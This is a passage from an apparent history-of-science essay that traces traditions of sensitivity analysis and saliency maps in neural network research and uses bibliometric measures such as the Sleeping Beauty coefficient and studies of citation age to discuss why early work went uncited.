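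Neural network research as a whole was continuous by either standard, since the core idea of training layered networks by gradient descent survived from 1986. But the early methods of analysis had no shared plan, because people developed them to save measurements, shrink networks, control machines or map the brain. Sensitivity analysis of tabular data does form a tradition in Laudan's sense, running from Zurada through the ecologists to the NeuralSens package of 2022, with each stage building on the last. The work on images from Erhan to Yosinski forms another. Both traditions use the same derivative, but they differ in their problems, data and standards of success, and up to 2015 they were linked mainly by the work of Müller's and Hansen's groups.

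### Sleeping papers and young reference lists

Bibliometrics, the statistical study of publications, has a measure for papers that go unnoticed and later become important. Ke, Ferrara, Radicchi and Flammini introduced it in 2015 in *Defining and identifying Sleeping Beauties in science*. They draw a straight line from a paper's citations in its first year to those in its best year, and add up how far the actual citations fall short:

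B = Σₜ (ℓₜ − cₜ) / max(1, cₜ)

Here cₜ is the number of citations in year *t* after publication, ℓₜ is the height of the line in that year, and the sum runs up to the best year. A paper with no citations for ten years and then 20 in year ten scores 2 × (0 + 1 + … + 9) = 90. One whose citations rise steadily by two a year scores zero.

Ke and his co-authors applied this measure to 22 million papers and found that delayed recognition is not exceptional. No clear line separated papers recognised late from ordinary ones, and many of the late ones were taken up in a different discipline from their own. A 1990s sensitivity paper that computer vision researchers began citing years later would fit this pattern, but the measure detects only papers whose citations eventually rise. A paper that receives one citation every year scores zero, however many people later reinvent its method, because the new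 citations go to the reinventions. Delayed recognition might describe Optimal Brain Surgeon, which gained a new use when networks grew too large for phones, though that paper was hardly neglected in the 1990s. It does not describe the 1995 saliency map, because that idea became famous through other people's papers.

*Forgotten Knowledge* (Singh, Rungta, Yang and Mohammad, 2023) examined how far back researchers cite, using about 71,500 papers on language technology. About 62% of the works these papers cited were no more than five years old, and about 17% were more than ten years old. Of the 77 references in the four later-period papers without early-period entries, 81% were at most five years old and 6% were over ten. Four papers are a tiny sample, and some of this preference for recent work was unavoidable because the papers were about large image networks that had existed for only a few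 years.

The timing is evidence against attributing the missing citations to a general decline in citing older work. Singh and her co-authors found that the median age of works cited in language research rose from 1990 until 2014, then began to fall. Erhan, Simonyan, and Zeiler and Fergus all wrote before the fall began, though the trend may have been different outside language research.

Later studies confirm the fall but disagree about its size and meaning. In *Is there really a citation age bias in NLP?* (2024), Nguyen and Eger found that the average age of references in several branches of AI dropped from over 12 years in 2013 to under 7 in 2022. They attribute this to how quickly these fields produce new results, not to a bias against old ones. In *Citation Amnesia* (2025), Wahle and co-workers compared language technology with 20 other fields. By their measure, the age of citations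 had fallen from its peak by 12.8% in language technology and 5.5% in machine learning, and the growing number of publications did not account for the drop. Such a decline came too late to explain the gap of 2009 to 2013. It could more plausibly have influenced the 2017 and 2018 tests of saliency maps, which do not appear to cite the ecologists' comparisons, even though Bach and colleagues had cited them in 2015.
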